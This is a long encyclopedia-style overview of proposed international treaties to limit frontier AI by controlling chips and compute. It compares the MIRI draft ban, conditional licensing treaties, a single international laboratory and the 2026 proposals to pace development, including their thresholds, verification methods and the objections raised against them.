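# Treaty designs for governing frontier AI chips and compute

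## AI chips, compute and the parts of a treaty

Since about 2023, researchers and campaign groups have been drafting international agreements that would limit the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the chips it needs. An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The drafts differ on many points, including whether work on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, should stop altogether or continue under licence. Nearly all of them would govern compute, which means both computing capacity and the amount of computation a task uses. As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement on AI compute exists.

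### Why drafters aim at chips

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to train a model. The trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Data, algorithms and weights are all information, so anyone with a copy can easily make another. Governments have struggled to contain such information. In the 1970s, for example, the United States tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that an authority can find, withhold and count, and because very few firms make them.

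Several features of AI chips would help a treaty govern them. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip now used as the field's standard for comparison, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, but they cannot measure a research team's talent this way. Few can afford a large cluster, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all of the advanced chips, so a treaty could monitor production at a small number of sites.

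Governing AI through chips depends on developers needing large amounts of compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists this need first among its reasons for verifying AI agreements through hardware, and notes that the compute used in frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade. Developers pay for this growth because more compute has helped produce better models. Researchers have found scaling laws, under which a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. Particular abilities are less predictable and sometimes appear suddenly, so a limit on compute only roughly limits what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some narrow models could be dangerous even with very little compute.

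Algorithms are a more serious difficulty, because they keep improving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. For this reason, it restricts some research as well as chips. The text, referred to here as the MIRI draft agreement, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

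Chip controls are also much better at limiting the training of a model than its spread. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running one copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and a thief can carry the weights across a border on a disk. The MIRI team therefore wants the limit to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to police ordinary use too.

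Besides finding the chips, governments need to know what they are being used for. A satellite image can show a data centre but not what its machines are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that governments can rule out a secret project if they can account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that those chips are being used for something harmless.

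### Training, inference and the units of compute

Training means repeatedly passing data through a model and adjusting its weights until it performs well. Most of the computation has traditionally gone into the first stage, pre-training. Post-training is further training of an existing model, for instance by fine-tuning it on specialised material or rewarding it for answers that people prefer. Inference is running the finished model to do work for its users. One training run takes far more computation than one answer to one user, but models produce many answers, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already used most of the world's AI compute. The same chips can do all three jobs, which complicates any treaty meant to stop one and permit another.

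The MIRI draft defines post-training more broadly than engineers do. It counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect as post-training, and it sets the compute ceiling for post-training at a tenth of the ceiling for new models. Otherwise a developer could use the full allowance for new models to improve an existing frontier model, and so get well past the frontier without breaking the rules.

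The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. FLOP is the total number of these operations, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs per second. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and a developer could try to exploit this to stay under a limit. The MIRI draft prevents this by counting either the actual operations or their equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

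Because chips differ in speed, drafters need a common measure for adding them up. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100: 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The computation in a training run then follows from four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Take a made-up run on 10,000 H100s for 90 days, with utilisation at one half, which is the share that the MIRI team assumes in its own cost estimates:

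10,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is roughly ten times the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025.

The same arithmetic explains why a treaty might limit the rate of computation as well as the total. Sixteen H100s at half their peak speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling for a new model. The draft therefore requires monitoring only for a "covered chip cluster", which is any linked set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as linked if they share a site, if the connections between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job. The draft also limits the cluster's memory, to make it harder for developers to spread one training run over many small sites.

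It is uncertain how well that would hold. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes a worst case in which developers can split a training run among distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so rules must cover small facilities too. In addition, no clear technical line separates AI chips from other advanced processors, and the MIRI draft covers any hardware that an owner could effectively repurpose for AI.

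### The questions a treaty must answer

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them, and the technical mechanisms that make enforcement possible. Turning these three parts into a working text means answering seven questions.

- What does the treaty limit? It can cap the total computation in a training run, the size of a cluster, the production or sale of chips, or several of these together. A compute threshold is the amount or rate of computation above which a rule applies, and one treaty may have several, with monitoring or licensing at a lower level and prohibition at a higher one.
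- Who belongs? A state party is a country legally bound by the treaty. Drafters have proposed everything from near-universal membership to a bargain between two governments, and they also have to say how members treat countries that stay out.
- How do the parties check compliance? They can use national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensing. They can send people, including on a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site suspected of a violation. Or they can rely on an on-chip mechanism, a security feature that reports or limits what the chip does.
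- Who decides? Somebody has to approve inspections, interpret the definitions and settle disputes, and the voting rule determines whether one government can block all of this.
- How do the rules change? Ratifying an amendment can take states years, which is slow for a technology in which a threshold may go stale within one. Some treaties use tacit acceptance instead: a change takes effect unless a party objects by a deadline.
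- How does a party leave? The answer matters more where breakout time is short, meaning the time a state needs to reach a prohibited capability once it stops complying. A country that keeps its data centres when it withdraws may need very little.
- What follows a violation? The MIRI draft begins with diplomacy and sanctions and leaves room for members to disrupt a forbidden project by other means.

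Existing proposals differ in how fully they address these questions. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found that only four named a compute threshold, while the others concentrated on verification and didn't specify one. The April 2026 survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the international proposals it reviewed depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as metering inside the chip and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. The MIRI draft initially avoids this problem by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, which requires less new engineering but much more political tolerance.

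### The older treaties

Drafters borrow heavily from four bodies of international law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties. It bars the recognised nuclear-weapon states from passing on their weapons and bars its other members from acquiring any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under the treaty, on terms it negotiates separately with each country.

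The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a whole class of weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks. A permanent organisation in The Hague inspects declared sites, and any member can request a challenge inspection of another. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drew on both this convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty for an early draft moratorium on dangerous AI development.

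The US–Soviet Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a category of land-based missiles, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut both countries' long-range nuclear forces. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START as perhaps the closest parallel to an AI agreement. START ran for 15 years and let a party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests".

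The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricts trade in them with countries that haven't joined. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed by a qualified majority vote, which binds all members without new ratification.

Scher and colleagues write that such precedents show governments have been willing to adopt a mechanism, but leave open whether it would work for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a mixed record even for nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and built weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same.

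### Four positions

Diplomacy has so far produced only preliminary talks. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to begin discussing a common framework for AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Written proposals are far more ambitious and fall into four broad groups.

The MIRI draft treaty represents the camp that wants a ban. It would prohibit AI training above a low compute ceiling and monitor all large clusters until researchers can show they know how to build superintelligent systems safely. The United States and China would lead, but the treaty would work only if almost every other country joined or complied, because a single project outside the treaty could defeat its purpose.

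Another type of treaty would license frontier development or make it conditional on safety. Koopmanschap and Barten put *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) in this group. Both proposals would require licences for large training runs and forbid the very largest, so they differ from a ban partly in degree. Their ceiling on training runs is a thousand times higher than MIRI's.

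A third approach starts with the countries that make chips and the equipment behind them. Haydn Belfield, a co-author of the Sastry paper, has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments have gone some way towards cooperation among suppliers, if not towards his goal: the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in November 2026 on protecting AI supply chains against theft, smuggling and disruption, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

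The remaining camp would begin with limited commitments between Washington and Beijing, such as warning each other of serious AI incidents and sharing methods for testing advanced systems. President Trump said in November that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or when negotiations would start. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek version of his December article for *Foreign Affairs*, Trager (2026) sees little hope for now that the two countries will accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He would start with a new international body that sets AI standards, modeled on those in global finance.

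## The case for a ban on large training runs, enforced through chip control

Supporters of a ban believe that AI developers could make an irreversible mistake. The MIRI draft agreement starts from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction is reason enough to stop, so they don't ask governments to accept the book's whole argument. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most respondents evidently put the chance lower, but nuclear regulators insist on precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than 10% and would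 kill far fewer people.

### Why its supporters want to stop early

A modern model's behaviour emerges from training instead of being written line by line, and developers find out what a model can do by building and testing it. A rule that banned dangerous capabilities would therefore apply only once a dangerous model existed. The MIRI team says it would prefer to limit capabilities, but settles for limiting computation because an inspector can measure that in advance. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver should brake now because they know the edge is getting closer but can't see it.

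Stopping after dangerous models exist would be much harder because finished models are easy to copy and run. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that even a government that honestly deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy survived. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, considers creating such a model almost impossible to reverse.

A halt by one country would not last. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates are rough, but they explain why the draft treaty aims to include nearly every country.

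The remaining argument is that governments could still find most of the world's AI computing capacity, because it sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett expects this to get harder. Smugglers leave no sales records, and a government that sees a ban coming may stockpile chips or put them in secret military sites. He considers widespread proliferation effectively irreversible. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being close, or even on wanting a ban, because Barnett notes that governments would need largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI development as to stop it.

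### How the MIRI draft would work

The draft has fifteen articles. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system day to day, under a council whose only initial members would be the United States and China.

Suppose a company in a member country wants to train a translation model using 10²³ FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s under three days at half their peak speed. That is below the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP but above 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts. The company's government must report the run in advance, with all the code and an estimate of the computation, and give the technical body supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. During the run, the technical body can ask for saved copies of the unfinished model,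 and can halt training if the model shows worrying abilities.

Developers need no permission for training runs below 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to do that much computation, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed this threshold by accident. The technical body can exempt fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, even for runs above the ceiling.

These approval rules are stricter than those in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the book draft treaty), published in September 2025 to accompany the book. The book draft treaty has the same training limits but puts a global agency in charge of approvals. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, unless the agency has asked for more time. The MIRI draft replaced that default with a requirement that two rival powers sign, so either can delay mid-sized AI projects in every member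 country.

People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had openly released weights, so the drafters consider a recall unrealistic. They would instead limit further training of those models.

To enforce these rules, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member must find every covered chip cluster (any above 16 H100-equivalents) on its territory and move it into a declared facility. By the same deadline, it must submit a register of these clusters that lists their location, the type and number of chips, how the chips are connected and, where possible, their serial numbers. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors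 have overseen its destruction, so nobody can report working chips as broken and keep using them.

Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors could secure and monitor them. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

Inspectors would track the high-bandwidth memory and processors for new chips through fabrication, packaging, testing and assembly until the finished chips reach a declared site. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips, so that no country builds up enough capacity to leave the agreement and race ahead in AI development.

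Members must accept continuous checks on what the chips inside declared sites are doing. The draft lists resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared jobs. If these can't rule out forbidden work, the chips must be switched off. Occasional visits would not be enough, because a large data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would reach the 10²⁴ ceiling in under six hours.

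### Why the ban extends to research

A fixed limit on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that the drafters assume, a training run at the legal ceiling would after *t* years be as good as a much larger run today:

equivalent computation today = 10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP

After four years, that comes to about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Only about 30 models had passed even 10²⁵ by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, and GPT-4 was the first.

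The limit on unmonitored clusters would weaken at the same rate. To keep the same assurance about what people could build in secret, governments would have to divide the limit of 16 H100-equivalents by three every year, and after three years they would be monitoring single chips. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which the drafters think may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible. Barnett reports estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the top of that range, the cluster limit would fall below one chip within the first year.

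Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required about sevenfold, according to one estimate the drafters cite. That equals nearly two years of average progress. A different approach to AI might hardly need specialised chips.

The draft therefore restricts research into training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable, make them much cheaper to build, or spread training across unmonitored sites. It also restricts research into manufacturing chips and making them faster or more efficient. An efficient data centre draws less power and is easier to hide, and a new manufacturing method could bypass the few plants that inspectors watch. For each restricted topic, the technical body decides whether scientists may continue under monitoring or must stop. Members may not fund, teach or publish banned work.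 Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

Governments have restricted research before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in a private laboratory. Scher acknowledges that this rule may violate the First Amendment and that the courts have never settled the question.

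Enforcement is a bigger problem than precedent. The drafters propose that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside former AI laboratories. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier work, so the list of people to watch could be short. The list of approved training techniques would also help a little, because an unfamiliar method in a monitored run would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

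Scher nevertheless calls this one of the plan's weak points and describes its methods as a "kitchen sink approach". A few people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers could easily escape notice. Tracking researchers also helps only while humans do most of the research. If AI systems can do it, inspectors have to find out how every capable model is being used, which Scher considers a much harder problem.

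I find no easy way around this.

Inspectors would find the research rules harder to verify than any other part of the agreement, but without those rules the chip rules would become ineffective within a few years. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months.

### What members would get

Only members could own or make AI chips at significant scale. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. The drafters present this as an incentive to join, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. Members could also offer security and access to computing, and impose sanctions on countries that refuse to join.

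The rules for chipmaking equipment are tighter. Even a sale between two members would need the council's unanimous approval. The drafters worry that a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. AI chips typically last only a few years, but a factory can keep making them for much longer.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and its disputed status would complicate its membership in the treaty. The drafters suggest copying the approach it takes to nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by the NPT's principles and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States.

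The offer would appeal most to countries that want their own data centres. Under the draft, outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, so a country content to rent would lose little by staying out. The draft mentions that members could cut off this access too, but doesn't require it.

### Two other designs

In 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* had already proposed the same ceiling as MIRI's treaty, 10²⁴ FLOP, with national regulation starting at 10²¹. Both treaties would ban developing models above the ceiling, but the 2023 one would also ban possessing and using them. Read literally, it would have forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, which was then only months old.

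The earlier treaty provided for much less enforcement. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips and agree to negotiate later over outside inspections and an international agency. The treaty did not restrict research. Members would meet every year in Geneva to review the ceiling, which they expected to lower as algorithms improved. The text defined FLOP as 32-bit operations, which left unclear how to count training at lower precision. MIRI's draft specifies most of what the earlier treaty left to future talks.

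*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments temporarily halt training above a chosen threshold. It would build much of the control into the hardware. Chips could have a built-in limit on computation, need a licence to keep running, or work only in fixed groups. Large clusters could shut down automatically if they exceeded the threshold. A global registry would also track chips, sellers would check who their customers are, and governments would control exports and production.

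The proposal takes most of these mechanisms from earlier MIRI work on verification but combines them differently. The MIRI draft initially relies on inspectors because its authors don't trust today's chips to enforce limits on their own use. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of their mechanisms, particularly the changes to hardware, are not ready for use. None of the mechanisms they list restricts research. They would have experts lower the threshold whenever tests show that developers can reach a given level of performance with less computation.

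That spares scientists a ban, but it brings back the problem of shrinking clusters, because each time the experts lower the threshold, governments have to control smaller and more numerous groups of chips. A pause of a year or two might survive this, but one lasting decades, as the MIRI team has in mind, probably would not.

### The costs and the objections

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement, the world would give up the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might leak commercial or military secrets. AI companies and financial markets would suffer too. In his talk, Scher compared the roughly $10 billion market for ozone-depleting chemicals at the time of the Montreal Protocol with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion in 2025. The comparison is loose, because the size of a market and the value of a company are different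 measures, but the AI industry clearly has much more to lose.

The authors also admit that governments could abuse powers to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That would require a superintelligence that obeys its builders, which the authors think unlikely with current methods. They expect disaster whether or not it obeys. Someone who expects no disaster in either case would have good reason to worry more about the surveillance.

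Critics have mostly called the idea unworkable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) explains their argument that all states might be better off with a moratorium, but each would still gain by breaking it. The paper also quotes a warning from AEI, an American think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The MIRI team largely agrees about unilateral action, which is why it wants a verified agreement with China.

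A harder objection is that states have an incentive to cheat. Scher answers that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence nobody can control would kill its makers along with everyone else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* similarly finds that under certain conditions a moratorium serves a state's own interest, though it sees limited room for one at present. Both arguments depend on what governments believe. A leader who expects to control superintelligence will think it worth cheating to get, and inspections would have to deter that leader because fear of losing control would not.

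Another criticism comes from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which finds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues two claims "far less fully" than the rest: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that governments must enact it now. The MIRI paper addresses both, but says it will not fully defend the claim that developers are failing to make AI safe. Its case for acting early is better supported than its case that only a ban will suffice, because the case for acting early rests on how easily models and chips spread. Whether only a ban will suffice depends on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and experts disagree widely about that.

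The main alternatives to a ban rest on more optimistic assumptions. Some AI companies hope AI systems can do the safety research, in which case a short pause might be enough. The MIRI team replies that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones too dangerous to rely on. It accepts that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. Others would invest in defences against misuse, as societies do with most dangerous technologies. The MIRI team supports this but expects some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, to remain much cheaper to carry out than to stop.

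A long halt becomes harder to enforce if chips keep accumulating, because a secret project can then catch up faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this problem in a different scheme, Plan A, in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. In one case, a rival six months behind, with as much compute as the leader, needs 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The MIRI draft would slow the growth in compute by restricting chip research, and its council could limit chip production. But the production limit is optional, and these results suggest it should be compulsory.

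Some people would go further and destroy the chips. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. The drafters chose to keep the chips because existing AI is useful and they believe inspectors can monitor it.

It is also unclear how the ban would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* observes that most proposals to limit AI development plan for an end, because broad restrictions give up so many benefits. The MIRI team suggests lifting its restrictions once safety researchers have years of demonstrated success and governments can control misuse. But the fifteen articles don't include these conditions as a test, and they give the agreement unlimited duration. The 2023 treaty was more explicit in letting its agency lift the moratorium on compelling evidence that the agency could build superintelligence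 safely.

The authors concede that governments are not willing to sign such an agreement. MIRI argues that political will can appear suddenly, for instance after a crisis or a near miss, and suggests smaller US–China steps in the meantime. Waiting for a crisis is risky, since a serious one might involve the kind of model the ban is supposed to prevent. When Scher and colleagues published the draft in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still judged it technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective.

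## The case for licensed or conditional frontier development

Governments that won't ban all large training runs might still agree to stop the dangerous ones. Several proposals would let companies keep building frontier models if they accept outside checks, and would halt development only when those checks reveal too much risk. Some also set a limit that no licensee may exceed, and others would reserve the most advanced work for a single international laboratory.

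### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) sets out the plainest version, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The proposal is a list of provisions and, unlike the MIRI draft, does not include full legal text.

The process starts with a compute threshold. Any model above it needs review, ideally including models that governments build for military use. The treaty does not specify the threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States and several other countries, would choose it, decide how to calculate it and revise it over time. They could add other measures, because compute is only a rough sign of risk.

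In the audits that follow, the institutes or other public bodies would test the model during development, at intervals the institutes approve. They would need more access than an ordinary user has, up to seeing the weights and the signals inside the model as it runs, and being able to train it further. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management, including whether its staff take safety seriously. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a fixed level. The US nuclear regulator, for example, has set a level of less than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core.

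If the institutes find that a model poses an "unacceptable risk", governments must make sure its development pauses. The risk could come from misuse, loss of human control or some other malfunction.

The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause applies only once they determine that it does. An audit may well establish neither, and the wording does not settle what happens then. The developer would have to wait under a strict reading but could continue training under a lenient one.

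National testing creates a further problem because, as Scholefield and colleagues note, an institute may only get deep access to models developed in its own country. The institutes would therefore have to accept one another's results. The British and American institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the United States and China would find this much harder. When the treaty appeared, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. Under the conditional treaty, China might have to take an American agency's word that an American model is safe, whereas the MIRI draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a large run.

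### Licences with a ceiling

The conditional treaty sets no ceiling on model size, so any model may go ahead if it passes its audits. Two other plans combine licences with a ceiling. *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent extinction from AI for at least 20 years, long enough to build a stable international system. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to "close the gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than humans, but let developers keep building powerful tools that people control.

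According to Koopmanschap and Barten, both plans require a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit it above 10²⁷. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at half its peak speed would take nearly eight months to reach that ceiling.

Both also limit processing speed. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 100 H100s, and allows no more than 10¹⁹, or about 10,000 H100s. Aguirre's two limits are ten times higher. A training cluster running continuously at the upper limit in *A Narrow Path* would need more than three years to use up the training allowance, so the speed limit would constrain most developers first. Aguirre applies his upper speed limit to inference, where it restricts how much work a finished system can do in a given time.

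*A Narrow Path* also proposes requiring a licence for changes that make an existing model more capable, regardless of how much computation they take. A rule based on training compute alone would miss some of these changes, because a developer can sometimes improve a model a great deal with little extra training.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre's example of how to introduce the limits starts with the US government asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the ceiling. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. Since TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, the last condition would cover few of those chips unless it also included American designs. The government then urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift its own pause if they refuse. Within about a year, it sets up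 a licensing system at home. This would be quicker than negotiating a treaty first, but the American pause might not last long if China refused despite the warning.

The chips would enforce part of the licence. *Keep the Future Human* describes a meter that permits a certain amount of training or inference and then requires new permission. If each allowance is small, the authority can switch a model off by not renewing its allowance. A chip could also help produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation behind a model.

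These controls only work on chips that the authority knows about. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, *A Narrow Path* includes on-site inspectors but not challenge inspections, and would use satellites, aircraft and power-use data to find hidden data centres. The comparison lists neither type of inspection for Aguirre's plan, and no method for finding hidden data centres. The MIRI draft has all of these measures. A licensing treaty would need many of them too, because a developer who expects to fail an audit has a reason to hide chips.

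### One laboratory for the most advanced work

A licence still leaves companies and countries racing each other up to the limit. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose ending the race by giving the most advanced work to one body. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) MAGIC would bring leading experts together in a single secure facility. A global moratorium would make it illegal for everyone else to train models above a compute threshold, and members would monitor and control hardware to enforce it.

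*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes that the laboratory have an isolated computer network, security clearances for staff and regular tests for weaknesses. Its researchers would study how to control very powerful systems and develop ways to evaluate them. The world would get the benefits of new work once political leaders and AI experts had judged it safe.

This amounts to a ban for private companies, but it is less drastic for governments because research continues and members share in it. A joint laboratory might also attract technical staff whom an international regulator would otherwise struggle to hire. Tolga Bilge's proposed Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation includes a similar laboratory but also sets a higher limit that even the laboratory may not cross.

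Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international laboratory. Pooling development removes the commercial pressure to cut corners, but the laboratory could still lose control of a model or have it stolen. It would also need a way to judge when to stop, and members would have to agree on who makes that judgement. A government that distrusted the judgement would already have given up its own frontier projects.

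### The 2026 proposals to pace development

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for something looser. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the letter calls on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In automated AI research, AI systems do the work that produces their successors. Granting the request would not by itself oblige any country to slow down.

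Fist, Khan and colleagues set out the think tank's own, more specific version in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would first define the point at which automated research becomes severely risky. Past that point, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Internationally, the think tank recommends using the US–China dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, partly because governments might regulate badly.

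Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the idea in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
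- The United States and other democracies "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible", while taking the problem of verification seriously.

Only the last step concerns an agreement with China, and it commits governments to try to reach one. It doesn't specify a compute threshold or inspection system. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, restates this step as seeking coordination with China on AI safety while keeping export controls. The second essay also outlines principles for legislation, including "speed limits" to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, but does not present them as treaty terms. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

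Amodei's terms offer China little. He would keep chips from China while asking for its cooperation, whereas the MIRI draft offers access to chips as a reward for joining. He also wants stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's answers), according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. In a reader's letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci objected that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate with people who label it a "grave danger". He suggested starting from what both sides stand to lose.

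Some supporters of a slowdown would go further than Amodei. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) argues for moving from voluntary pledges and independent evaluation to binding rules and an international enforcement body. Pacing enforced this way would be close to the conditional treaty.

### Why keep building

A ban gives up the benefits of more advanced AI even if that AI would have been safe. Under a conditional treaty, a developer whose models pass their audits loses only some time and the money spent on the audits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but even if advanced AI would improve medicine only modestly, an unnecessary ban lasting decades would lead to many preventable deaths.

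Restrictions would also depend on what auditors find, so governments could tighten them as the evidence of danger grows. This approach appeals to people who think the MIRI team is too pessimistic, since they can agree to a test without first agreeing on what it will find.

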